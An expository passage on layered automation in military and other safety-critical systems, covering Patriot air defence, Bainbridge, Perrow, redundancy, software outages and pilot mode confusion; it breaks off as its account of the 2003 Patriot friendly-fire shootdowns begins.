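# Layered automation, operator overload and fault diagnosis in military systems

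## Layers of automation and the operator who supervises them

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do with their senses, judgement or hands. In a modern weapon system, most of that work runs through several automatic functions, one feeding the next. An automation layer is an automatic function that takes its inputs from other automatic functions, or directs, checks or overrides them. Examples include a monitor that checks an autopilot and software that divides targets among missile batteries. Armed forces usually add a layer to gain speed or to catch errors in existing automation. Operators then have more automation to understand, and when something breaks they must search all of it for the broken part.

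Operators of layered automation mostly do supervisory control: they set goals for the automation, watch it and intervene when needed, instead of controlling the process directly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defence, credits the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who developed it for long-range space flight. Signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so a ground crew can't steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan therefore proposed dividing control between the crew and an onboard computer. In the general scheme, the operator gives commands to one computer and gets advice from it, and that computer directs a second one that runs the process. The operator still has to plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, step in, and learn from the result.

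Sheridan also graded automation on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking, then reports to the operator always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator altogether. A single level rarely fits a whole weapon. A radar can follow aircraft with no human involvement while the decision to shoot waits for a person's approval. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to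 automate and how far to automate each one.

### An example air-defence stack

The stack below is simplified. Real systems divide the work differently, and one computer may perform several of these functions. Identification friend or foe (IFF), in the third row, is equipment that queries an aircraft electronically and recognises a friendly reply.

| Function | What it takes in | What it passes on | What the operator sees |
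|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echoes, along with clutter and interference | Detections: a direction, a distance, a time | Usually nothing directly |
| Tracker | Successive detections | Tracks: an estimated position, speed and heading for each object | A moving symbol |
| Identification | Tracks, IFF replies, rules about speed, height and route | A label, such as friend, unknown or ballistic missile | The symbol's shape or colour |
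| Engagement logic | Labelled tracks, launcher status, the current mode | A ranking of targets, and a recommendation or order to fire | A list, and a prompt or a notice of launch |
| Network coordination | Tracks and labels from many units | A shared air picture, and targets assigned to units | Tracks from beyond the unit's own radar, and orders |
| Alerting or decision aid | The outputs of the other functions, plus equipment status | Alarms and suggested actions | A light, a tone or a message |

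The radar forms the base because it takes its input from the sky. The other five functions are automation layers as defined above.

Little raw data reaches the crew of the US Army's Patriot missile system. The radar handles detection, identification, tracking and missile guidance, according to a Patriot soldier interviewed for White's military public-affairs article, *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*. Three people in a truck-mounted shelter judge whether they can engage a track. They receive a combined air picture over a data link, and higher headquarters tells them what is or is not a threat. One of the officers said they may have as little as 30 seconds to decide.

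The Army has lately been extending the network coordination layer. Its Integrated Battle Command System connects Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and separate Sentinel surveillance radars on one fire-control network, according to *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). In an August 2019 flight test, DOT&E reported, operators used the networked Sentinels to detect a stand-in for a cruise missile and form a composite track of it at a distance the Patriot radar did not cover. The Army flew another missile test with the system on 2 October 2025, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. Networking the radars extends the system's reach, but it also means that a single symbol on the screen may now combine data from several radars in several places.

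A mode is a setting or state that determines how a system responds to a given input. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire at a track labelled hostile until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The difference is roughly the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan's scale. It affects only the firing decision, since detection and tracking are automatic in both modes.

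A fault is an underlying defect, and a symptom is an observable effect of it. Suppose a crew sets up a radar with its bearing one degree out. At 100 kilometres, the radar places every aircraft about 1.7 kilometres from its true position, and the tracker correctly follows the displaced positions it receives. The network also receives a correct position from a neighbouring radar, so it may register two aircraft where there is one, and the IFF reply may attach to only one of them. The operator then sees an unidentified aircraft flying beside a friendly one. This looks like an identification problem, but the fault is in the radar's alignment, and every layer in between has worked as designed.

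To sort this out, the operator has to keep both tracks in mind, compare sources, perhaps call the neighbouring unit, and go on watching the rest of the sky. Thirty seconds is not much time for such a comparison. Cognitive overload occurs when tasks demand more attention, memory or time than a person has.

### Why the layers accumulated

Anti-aircraft gunners had a simpler job, according to Hawley and colleagues. Crews in the gun era found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at anything that threatened them or the assets they guarded, and commanders made little effort to coordinate units. Early radar improved range and accuracy but didn't change this arrangement much. Long-range bombers began to change it in the mid-1950s. Defenders now had to destroy aircraft carrying weapons of mass destruction while they were still far away, and the missiles for doing so cost too much to fire in quantity.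 Somebody had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each bomber, and keep those missiles away from friendly fighters pursuing the same target.

Computers gradually took over that choice. From the late 1950s to the 1970s, the Army introduced Missile Mentor and then Missile Minder, command systems that carried orders and status reports over electronic data links. Missile Minder also recommended which unit should engage which threat, and operators could let it generate battle commands automatically. Patriot, fielded in the early 1980s, put part of the decision logic inside the weapon. In terms of the example stack, the Army built network coordination first, added a decision aid to it, and then placed engagement logic underneath, in each battery.

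The speed and number of incoming threats drove most of this automation and remain the best reasons for it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, considers ballistic-missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. An attack with many missiles at once could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot. But the Army gave Patriot its automatic mode without a careful analysis of need and, by Hawley's account, partly because the logic was available. A contractor's engineer told him that it came from Safeguard, a near-autonomous system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, where misidentification was far more likely.

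Another motive for automation is smaller crews, for which the clearest figures come from merchant shipping. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, report that automation lets 8 to 12 people operate a cargo ship or tanker that needed 30 to 40 four decades earlier. Automation reduces the work on the open ocean, but ship operators cut the crew to match, and the smaller crew has a harder time in port. Something similar could easily happen to a missile unit that sizes its crew for the quiet hours.

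When automation causes trouble, its owners usually add something to monitor it instead of removing it. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army kept the automatic mode and added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions. Hawley does not say how much of that oversight was software and how much was people, but either way the operator now had another check to coordinate with.

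Hawley and colleagues use the term "undisciplined automation" for automated systems that developers build without proper regard for the people in them. They write that such automation increases the monitoring load, because operators have less to do from moment to moment but more components, and therefore more status indications, to watch. Errors also move to a higher level, where they can do more damage, and training needs often rise. Good design can make the supervisor's job coherent but can't eliminate it, because, as the same primer notes, the operator of an automatic process becomes a supervisor whether the designer likes it or not.

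### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Much of this thinking goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers see the operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out. But designers also make errors, and these cause operating problems. More importantly, designers can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.

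That collection of tasks amounts to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find the fault, and both fade without use. A once-expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect and set the plant oscillating, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. The operator may also not know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in a hurry has had no time to do this. Since a take-over usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter load.

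Bainbridge thinks monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so designers must leave the watching to an automatic alarm. The operator will not notice when the alarm stops working, because he or she will have stopped checking a system that has run well for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge accepts that rare events may require "alarms on alarms", but warns that a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse people.

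Bainbridge finds the same regress in displays. A computer could show the operator the correct range for each variable at each stage of a process. But if it can calculate those ranges, it can also do the monitoring, and the operator must again wonder whether the computer is right. Designers installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more precisely, than a person can, so the operator usually cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by correcting for it until it can no longer compensate, an effect called masking. Bainbridge proposes adding another layer, in which the automatic system itself watches for unusual movements in the variables.

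She still favours automation in some cases. She would have the machine handle shutdown where that is simple and cheap, and she thinks failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She also cites research by Ephrath and Young in which manual control worked better for a single control loop, while an autopilot worked better in a busier cockpit simulator. Her paper argues from scattered evidence and does not measure how often operators fail. Later experiments on people who watch automation instead of controlling the process test parts of her argument more directly. The argument applies fairly well to air defence, though a missile crew's task is harder because it cannot stop an incoming missile by switching off its own equipment, whereas a plant operator can sometimes stop the process and think.

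### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Bainbridge explains why the operator is badly placed to handle a failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, used two properties of systems to explain why some failures are hard to follow. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned or unseen ways. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to stop or recover.

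Tight coupling and complexity can occur separately, and Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives an example of each case. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. When part of it fails, engineers can understand what has happened but cannot isolate the failure before it brings down other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, courses and committees affect one another in unplanned ways, but another teacher can cover for an absent one, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, hold that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity. That seems right for a system with many interconnected parts, where a disturbance in one part can quickly reach many others. The dam is a fair counterexample because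 its failures can spread along only a few paths.

Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will sooner or later have accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Dulac and colleagues reject this as too pessimistic because designers can reduce either property. The example stack can have both. The misaligned radar that shows up as an unidentified aircraft is a small example of interactive complexity. Coupling depends partly on the mode. In automatic mode, a wrong label can lead to a launch with no further human action. Semi-automatic mode adds a pause before launch, which loosens the coupling only if the operator has the time and knowledge to use it.

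Perrow argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex need central and local control at once, a conflict he could not resolve short of massive redesign. Tight coupling favours central control because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, but only the people close to the equipment can make sense of the small failures that combine in odd ways in a complex system. Patriot's chain of command contains this conflict. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force held the authority for any Patriot shot, while the Army trained the soldiers in the shelter to query the system about a doubtful track.

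## How an added layer creates new ways to fail

A new automation layer brings its own possible faults. It also combines with the existing layers, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of layers. A simple count of the combinations gives a sense of this growth but exaggerates what an operator has to deal with.

### Counting states and interactions

If a system has n layers and layer i has m_i modes, the system has at most m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n joint states, where a joint state is one choice of mode for every layer. The system also has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of layers, and in each pair one layer might disturb the other.

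Five layers with 3, 2, 4, 3 and 2 modes have at most 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 joint states and form 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs. Adding a sixth layer with 3 modes triples the maximum to 432 states and raises the number of pairs to 15. Whoever tests the whole system then has up to 288 more states to consider, although the new layer's designers may think of it as a three-way switch.

Two parts can each work as specified and still fail together. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander this way, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) recount in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The onboard software followed its requirements, treated the signals as a touchdown, and shut off the engines too early. A technician who tested the legs and the software separately would have found nothing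 wrong with either.

Still, both counts overstate the difficulty. Many pairs of layers never exchange anything, and many joint states can't occur. An interlock may rule out automatic firing in a training mode, for instance. Many other states call for the same response, so the operator doesn't have to tell them apart. Someone who only needs to know whether the weapon can fire without approval can sort all 144 states into two groups. But a person tracing a fault can't group states so freely, because two states that look identical on the console may have different causes.

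Counting states can also understate the problem, because it leaves out timing. The AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter of the early 1980s with three digital flight-control computers, had trouble with both the number of states and the timing. According to *Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984), it had eight main control laws (rules that turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces), three controller options for each law, and ten reconfiguration modes. Multiplied together, those make 240 combinations, and in four of the main modes the pilot could originally mix controller options as well. The engineers did not have time to test everything, so they fixed the controller combinations in advance and cut the failure tests to the basic requirements.

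The three computers also ran on separate clocks, and the tests did not explicitly cover the possible offsets between them. In flight, the computers sometimes switched submodes at slightly different moments and ran different control laws at the same time, which caused failures that nobody had predicted. In one case, each computer reported that the other two had failed. The pilot could no longer tell what the flight-control system was doing or reset it. The engineers called this a "nuisance failure" because it came from a software switch, not broken equipment. They changed the design so that the computers voted on the conditions for each submode switch.

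The designers had chosen three computers to save money. Mackall (1988) explains in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* that earlier systems needed four channels to continue a mission after any two failures. Three would be enough if the system could pick the good channel when only two remained, and they would cost less to buy and maintain. But this required each channel to be able to fly the aircraft alone. Ishmael and colleagues write that the result often looked like a set of partly independent components competing for control of the aircraft. Using three computers instead of four had made the logic among them much more complicated.

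### Safety layers and redundancy

Engineers added much of the AFTI/F-16's complexity to make it safer. Perrow argued that safety features in general can cause accidents as well as prevent them, because a backup or an automatic shutdown is one more part with its own connections and faults. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives the example of the Fermi nuclear reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked a pipe, which stopped coolant from reaching the core.

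Redundancy, the use of several parts to do one job, appeals to engineers because the arithmetic is so favourable. Suppose five sensors each report whether an aircraft is on the ground, and a computer accepts any answer that at least three of them give. Each sensor is wrong 1% of the time. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that three or more are wrong together is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

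The 10 is the number of ways to choose three sensors out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The vote is therefore wrong about once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in 100 for a single sensor.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts from one cause. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a single cause that affects all five at once, such as a defect in a shared power supply. That cause alone makes the vote wrong once in 1,000 cases, about a hundred times as often as the first calculation promised. Adding more sensors on the same power supply will not help. If every error came from the shared cause, the vote would be no better than one sensor. It would also be more misleading, because an operator who sees five sensors agree has little reason to doubt them. (A sensor vote figured in the loss of an F-35A at Eielson in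 2025.)

Hardware that looks separate on a diagram may still share a weakness. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid reservoir. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three.

The political scientist Scott Sagan took the argument further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. He argued that adding a part can make a system less safe. His example is an airliner that can fly on any one of its engines. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines. If, for illustration, each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, a single-engine aircraft crashes once in 1,000 flights. With two engines, the main danger is that either one fails violently, and the risk falls to about 0.8 in 1,000. A third engine adds another chance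 of a violent failure and raises the risk to about 1.2 in 1,000, which is worse than with one engine. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it put two engines on the 777.

Sagan's other two mechanisms involve people. One is "social shirking", in which people check less carefully because they expect others to catch the mistake. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) offers NASA's Genesis spacecraft as a possible example. It crashed after reviews by more than 100 people, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. The other mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan interprets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when an official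 reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold then disabled both seals. Other accounts blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of abnormal results, so his interpretation is open to dispute.

Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat a safety measure that gets in the way of their job. Patriot crews did something similar, although they worked around the automation for the sake of safety. Hawley reports in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that after the 2003 shootdowns, some units kept their launchers in standby so that the system could not fire automatically. The Army then added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must consent to each engagement. The extra setting made Patriot's behaviour easier to predict, but Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that such changes kept creating a need for more training.

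Several authors think the case against redundancy goes too far. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit, as Sagan accepts. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, criticises an earlier article in the same journal for overemphasising the pitfalls. He also distinguishes failures that spread from one part to another from failures with a common external cause. In practice, a barrier between two hydraulic lines may stop the first kind without preventing failures caused by contaminated fluid in both lines. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

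Designers can also make redundant parts different on purpose. Identical computers running identical software share every design error, and programmers who work separately may still make mistakes on the same difficult cases. According to *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures*, designs that are forced to differ can in theory fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, provided that one design handles well the conditions that defeat another. For the five sensors, mixing types may therefore help more than adding a sixth sensor of the same type. But a technician then has to understand several kinds of sensor and decide whether a disagreement between them is a fault or a normal difference.

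### The dispute over normal accidents

Perrow concluded that at Three Mile Island "the system caused the accident, not the operators", a line that appears in *High reliability organizations* (2019). He also doubted that the industry could run its nuclear plants safely.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others answered Perrow with counterexamples. Air traffic control and aircraft carriers are hazardous, yet both have gone for long periods with very few accidents. The researchers' school studies "high reliability organizations" and, by its own account in *Organizing for Reliability*, was prompted partly by Perrow's theory. They attribute the safety record to people looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, and letting the person with the relevant knowledge decide. They also count redundancy as a strength. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting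 of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranked sailor can call off a landing.

Leveson and colleagues think both camps rely on vague definitions. They point out that Perrow's ranking of industries does not match the accident record. He called aircraft and nuclear weapons complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He placed mining and manufacturing lower, but many mines and refineries have poor records. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the complexity of some systems from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. Designers can also reduce complexity or coupling, so two nuclear plants can differ a great deal in both, and Perrow could not judge the whole industry at once.

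Leveson and colleagues object that the high-reliability school studied unusually favourable cases. Air traffic controllers work in a system that was deliberately designed to be loosely coupled, and the aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather. Both used technology that had changed slowly and that people understood almost completely. Redundancy works well in such places because it guards against random failures of single parts, but it does not guard against design mistakes, because all the copies share them.

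They also explain that a carrier can trust a junior sailor to abort a landing because going around again is almost always safe over an empty sea. But at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A missile crew's position is more like the busy airport, because holding fire protects a friendly aircraft but leaves the defended site exposed if the track is a missile.

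Leveson and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about prediction. Perrow's theory cannot forecast which industries will have accidents, and nothing in it establishes that an accident is inevitable in a particular design. But they call his basic claim about complexity "obvious and correct", and they agree that redundancy makes a system harder to understand and operate. Their best counterexample, air traffic control, partly supports him, because it became safe by removing the coupling he warned about. The nuclear weapons record is weaker evidence against him. Leveson and colleagues concede that a reader could take the many near misses Sagan collected as proof of either sound defences or good luck.

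### Woods' theorem and dark debt

Software companies constantly add layers and keep detailed logs of what goes wrong, so their outages show unusually clearly how added layers affect fault-finding. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare three incidents. The resulting report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, opens with "Woods' theorem", named after David Woods of Ohio State. This is the claim that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of "any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". It is a generalisation from cases, and nobody at the workshop proved it or measured how rapid the decrease is.

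In one incident, a group of servers became so slow that even a simple command took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual in the main server or the network, and a backup server soon slowed down too. The cause was a log-processing program further along the chain, which had almost stopped accepting messages. This would normally have done little harm, but the company had installed a tool that recorded every command an operator typed, partly so that it could review incidents. The tool had to write each command to the blocked log before the command could run, so the commands the engineers typed to investigate the problem were delayed too, and they added to the traffic. The engineers considered a downstream cause only late in the response, and the system recovered once they shut down the log processor.

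Another incident began when a team tried to set up one test server. An automatic update tool spread the change to several hundred machines, where the new version of the web-server software failed to start. The engineers also lost their monitoring tools, which depended on the same software. The site stayed up on a few servers that had kept the old version because their update process was broken.

One participant proposed the name "dark debt" for weaknesses of this kind. Programmers already used the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that they take knowingly, can see in the code, and can fix later by rewriting it. Dark debt lies in the interactions between distant parts, and nobody recognises it until something fails. SNAFUcatchers trace much of it to the backups and error-handlers that engineers add because they expect parts to fail. Each of these layers has small defects that seem harmless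 alone.

The SNAFUcatchers argue that better design, code review and testing would not catch all such problems, because the companies already used these methods and the outages happened anyway. This shows that the methods are incomplete, but it doesn't show how many other outages they prevented. The companies also picked the incidents themselves, so three surprising cases cannot establish how common dark debt is.

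The engineers solved all three problems, although their knowledge was partial and sometimes wrong. They formed guesses, tested them and corrected their picture of the system. They mostly relied on typed commands and raw logs instead of the automated tools, which they treated as indirect or even opaque. They also had hours to work and colleagues to call on, and a missile crew cannot count on either. Similar difficulties may arise with teams of AI agents. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of existing research, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that when one agent's output feeds another, errors can grow and become hard to trace to their source.

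### When a layer reduces what the operator must know

Some layers make the operator's job easier. Encapsulation hides detail behind a simple interface so that the user can ignore it, and nobody could operate a modern weapon without a great deal of it. The AFTI/F-16 is unstable in pitch, but its computers correct it continually, so the pilot can move the stick without thinking about the corrections. The computers also limit how fast the aircraft can yaw, which makes it extremely resistant to spins. Without this layer, the pilot would have to watch for spins while struggling to keep the aircraft level.

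With encapsulation, an added layer can even reduce the number of states a system can reach. Suppose the three-mode sixth layer in the earlier example sets the modes of the other five. The upper bound still rises from 144 to 432, but the system can now reach only 3 of those states, and the operator has one choice to make. The AFTI/F-16's mission modes applied the same idea. In earlier fighters, Mackall notes, the pilot had to set up each avionics system separately for a mission. The AFTI/F-16's designers linked the flight controls, avionics and displays so that a single choice, such as air-to-air gunnery, would configure them all. One of their stated goals was to reduce the pilot's workload.

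Air traffic control works in much the same way on a larger scale. Designers divided the airspace into sectors and restricted how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next. A controller can therefore manage one sector without knowing the details of the others, and the wide spacing between aircraft leaves time to correct a mistake. The programmer Ward Cunningham described a similar benefit in software, writing in 1992 that a modular design let a team rewrite mature parts of a financial program many times, including changes that would otherwise have been too dangerous. Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a military example of a layer with a narrow, well-defined job.

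A layer reduces what the operator must know only if it works reliably in all the conditions the operator will meet and the parts behind it don't affect the rest of the system in hidden ways. The command-recording tool failed the second requirement because it could hold up every command on the server, even though it appeared only to observe them. The layer must also report its own status in terms the operator can act on. The AFTI/F-16 often failed to do this, because one warning light could stand for several conditions, and identifying a failed part sometimes required knowing the order in which the warnings had appeared.

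The hardest case is when the layer itself fails. The AFTI/F-16 had a backup controller in case a software error disabled all three main computers. The designers kept it simple to make it reliable, and at first they planned to leave out even the feedback that steadies the aircraft in pitch. But the backup did not limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it took over while the pilot was flying at the maximum angle, the aircraft would probably go out of control. The pilot would suddenly need to know about a danger that the main system had always handled. Ishmael and colleagues concluded that the backup should provide such protection during the changeover, even if that made it less simple. Once the aircraft was under control, the pilot could be trusted to fly gently and head home.

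Even a layer that meets all these conditions mainly helps the person using the system. The pilot needs to know which functions still work and what limits to observe, and a good interface can provide that in a few words. But a technician repairing the aircraft must examine the parts the interface was meant to hide.

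## How operators lose track of what the automation will do next

A simple interface over complicated automation helps only as long as the operator can predict what the automation will do. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its operator believes it is in. It can go unnoticed for a long time because two modes may behave identically until a particular event makes them respond differently. The operator then experiences an automation surprise, in which the system does something unexpected, or fails to do something expected, although every part is working as designed. The operator may reasonably conclude that something has broken and look for a fault that isn't there.

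### Surprises in the cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from airline pilots. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots of the Boeing 737-300 used its flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route unaided. Pilots use a keyboard unit to enter a whole flight plan, with speeds and altitudes for each stage. They use a separate panel to choose modes with buttons and set single targets, such as a heading, with knobs. The system gives them at least five ways to change altitude.

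The system also changes modes by itself, either when it reaches a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot selects a rate of climb so steep that the airspeed falls out of range, the system switches from holding the rate of climb to holding the speed, and the climb changes sharply without further input from the pilot. Psychologists already knew about mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Sarter and Woods argued that automatic mode changes add a further burden, because a pilot can lose track of the mode without having done anything.

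They began with a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 (15%) replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had previously flown another highly automated airliner, 42% reported surprises, compared with 72% of the others. These percentages are rough, because few pilots replied and those who had had trouble with the automation were probably more likely to do so. But an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by the psychologist Earl Wiener gave a similar result: about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said the automation still surprised them.

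One crew described a flight on which they had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so but did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the computer should have started the descent, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out why, they were well above the planned path. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

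Wiener had summarized such episodes in three questions that pilots commonly ask in these cockpits. "What is it doing?" applies to the cases in which pilots lost track of which target the system was following. "Why did it do that?" applies to the mode changes that nobody commanded, which accounted for 28 of the reports. "What will it do next?" is the hardest to answer, because a pilot can't predict the system's next action without knowing the answers to the other two.

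Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in training, then designed a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had found. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft, and six were about to finish their conversion course. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did and said.

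Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, several of which involved an emergency or a failure. One of the seven was to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to take-off thrust, so if the pilot only pulls the levers back, they move forward again. The pilot also has to disconnect the automatic throttle. Sixteen pilots left out this step when they described what they would do, and one of the four who included it did not know what would happen without it.

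Pilots also had to say how they would break off an automatic approach after the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams. A controller might order this to prevent a collision. Three pilots could name all three ways to do it, seven could name none, and another seven suggested at least one way that works and at least one that doesn't. Later the simulator cut the radio beam that marks the descent path, and the matching symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display.

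This was a small study of one aircraft type, and many of the results are based on what pilots said they would do. In a real take-off, a pilot whose hand is on the levers might feel them creep forward and hold them back, as two of the 20 said they would. We can therefore infer little from the percentages about how often such errors happen on airline flights, and even less about missile crews. Pilots did well at routine work but had gaps in their knowledge of unusual situations. This general pattern is better supported than the percentages, because it appeared in the questionnaire, the training sessions and the simulator.

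Pilots rarely ran into the gaps in their knowledge, so the gaps lasted. One pilot said after the simulated flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Most stuck to a few familiar methods, and when busy they would "escape" from the keyboard unit to the simpler panel. The displays also gave little feedback that might have corrected a wrong belief.

### Checking the machine against the user's beliefs

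Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel developed a way to search for such gaps before anyone operates the machine. The analyst describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another, including events that nobody commands, such as reaching 64 knots. The analyst then describes the user's picture of the machine in the same form, using only what the training, manual and display provide. This user model is usually much smaller. The analyst also has to decide which differences matter for the task, since nobody needs to know every internal state.

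A computer can then run the two models together. If the machine is in state s and the user model is in state u, an event e moves the pair

(s, u) → (M(s, e), U(u, e))

where M and U are the rules of the two models. If the user has no way of perceiving the event, u stays as it was while s changes. The search starts from the two initial states and follows every possible sequence of events until no new pairs turn up. A machine with 50 states and a user model with 10 can produce at most 500 pairs. Any pair that the search can reach, and in which the two models disagree about something that matters, is a possible mode confusion. The search also catches actions that the user expects to be available but the machine won't carry out, and changes that the machine can make but the user has never heard of.

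In the abandoned take-off, for example, the automatic throttle can be treated as having two states, "driving" below 64 knots and "holding" above. The 16 pilots who left out the disconnection seem to have had a model with one state, in which the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Above 64 knots, both models predict the same result when the pilot pulls the levers back. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle restores take-off thrust while the pilot expects the engines to stay at idle, and the search would report this mismatch.

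Finding the pair of states also narrows the possible repairs. The airline could teach pilots about both states, or the designers could remove the difference by making the automatic throttle disconnect whenever a pilot pulls the levers back. The designers could also display the state, but the 737-300 already showed a different abbreviation for each one, and only five of the 20 pilots expected to see both.

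Later researchers have written software that searches for automation surprises, and some have modelled the interface of a safety-critical system from its operating manual. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews these methods and describes formal verification as a mathematical proof about an "appropriately scaled" model of a system. The scaling matters because joint states multiply with every added layer. An analyst may have to simplify a large system before a computer can search it, and may remove the interaction that causes trouble.

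The method also assumes a user who remembers all the training and notices everything on the display. A mismatch therefore means that the interface or the training is inadequate even for such a user. Finding no mismatch is much weaker evidence that they are adequate, because real users forget training and miss information on the display.

### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles, which they engaged successfully. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the Army Research Laboratory's study of how the friendly fire happened.

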